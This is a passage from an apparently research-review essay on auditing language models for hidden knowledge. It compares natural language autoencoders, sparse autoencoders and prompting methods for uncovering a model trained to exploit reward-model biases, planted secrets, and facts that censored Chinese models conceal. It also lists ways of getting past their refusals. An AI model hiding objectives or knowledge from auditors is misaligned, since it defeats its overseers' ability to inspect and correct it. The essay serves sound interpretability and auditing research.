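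Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that agents without training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

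Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had directions for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently not for the idea that connects them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have mostly been a way to search the training data. This time, neither kind of autoencoder was trained on the documents.

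The natural language autoencoder still raised the agents' win rate when they could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the data from the first stage. In that case, a plain search for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The agents limited to first-stage data even did better than those with access to everything, which assumed the problem came from the later training and mostly searched that data.

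The improvement from under 3 to at least 12 percent is large, but I see three reasons for caution. First, the team read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When an autoencoder was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, its output often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

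Second, the team took the grading instructions from Bricken and colleagues and added a clause that gives credit for evidence from internal states. They had found that the original instructions undervalued reports based on such evidence, so the change may well be justified. But it favours the kind of evidence that natural language autoencoders produce.

Third, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also been trained on text about the Oxford study. Some of the references may have come from that training rather than from the activations. This matters for the claim that the activations carried the information, though not if the aim is only to find out what the model learned. A good control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often reward models still appear in its output.

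A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is also hard to use. Ten independent runs would produce at least one winning report 72 to 80 percent of the time, but without a grader who knows the answer, the auditor would have to recognise it among eight or nine wrong ones.

### Models that censor what they know

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used models that already concealed information. Language models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have learned at least some of the facts.

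The team wrote 960 questions on 12 such subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside 10 of them for tuning the methods. To make an answer sheet for the other 90, they collected 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. They kept facts that appeared in at least three of the responses and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500 facts. This answer sheet is weaker than one made of planted facts. If no method brings out a fact, the model may never have learned it, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

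The most reliable ways of getting true answers were simple:

- leaving out the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and having the model continue a plain text in which an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer
- putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in front of the question
- training the model further on examples of honesty that have nothing to do with China

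The last method had the largest effect on the smaller of the two models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten responses per question, it raised the share of facts that the model stated correctly from 26 to 73 percent. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them before this training. The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Encouraging honesty doesn't account for all of the improvement, because putting unrelated conversations before the question also helped, as did training on one ordinary chat dataset. Both may weaken the model's tendency to censor.

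Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers. In one, they showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Linear probes did about as well as this method on the smaller model and worse on Qwen3-32B. A probe takes much less compute to run, which may be reason enough to use one. The team left out answers that were partly true and partly false, so all these methods would probably do worse on a full set of responses. Simple prompting also did well when Karvonen and colleagues informally tested ways of detecting made-up answers.

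### Does a good score carry over?

The main objection to planted contents is that they may be simpler than anything a model learns in ordinary training. Training a model on a few hundred conversations about one word may leave traces of that word throughout its activations, and almost any method will then find the word.

In an earlier draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models for the secret word and the user's gender without any unrelated conversations, and the internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. But each secret still came from a single round of training, and they expect secrets that arise over a longer and more varied process to be more spread out and harder to find.

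If scores carried over, the methods that work on planted secrets should also work on censored facts. Some do and some don't:

| Method | Planted secrets, when asked directly | Censored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the model's reply | Over 90% success on two of three secrets | More facts than the baseline |
| Have the model write the user's next message | Over 90% success on two of three secrets | Less honest than the baseline |
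| Put example conversations first | Little or no effect | Among the best methods |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some help on two of three secrets | No clear benefit |

The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models, examples and scoring. The second row may also simply reflect how the two Qwen models behave when they write the user's message. One tends to stop early, and the other usually goes on to write a censored reply. Still, someone who chose a method by its score on the planted secrets could easily have picked the wrong one for the censored models. Similarly, activation oracles did better than the other internal methods on the secret word, but failed the no-activation control on Chinese models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

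Researchers need planted secrets to measure how often a method is wrong, because they rarely know the correct answer for a natural one. They can then check separately whether the method also works on real problems, and there is some evidence that natural language autoencoders do. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

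Nobody had planted this problem, and the training data independently confirmed the explanation, so the method can work on natural contents. But this is one success that the team chose to report, and we don't know how many other descriptions led to no useful finding. The planted tests do give a failure rate, but it may not apply to natural contents.

A method's failure to find a planted secret is also hard to interpret. The methods that missed the secret word may have had nothing to detect, because the model could refuse to answer without representing the word internally. Before blaming the method, a researcher should check that the model needs the secret to respond to the prompt, for example by using a prompt that asks for a hint.

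Researchers could also directly measure how planting a secret affects a method's score. They could train the same secret into three copies of a model, mixing in no unrelated examples for the first, ten per relevant example for the second and a hundred for the third, and confirm that all three copies learned it equally well. If the method's score falls steeply from one copy to the next, it was probably relying on traces of the narrow training, and its score on the first copy is a poor guide to how it will do on a deployed model.
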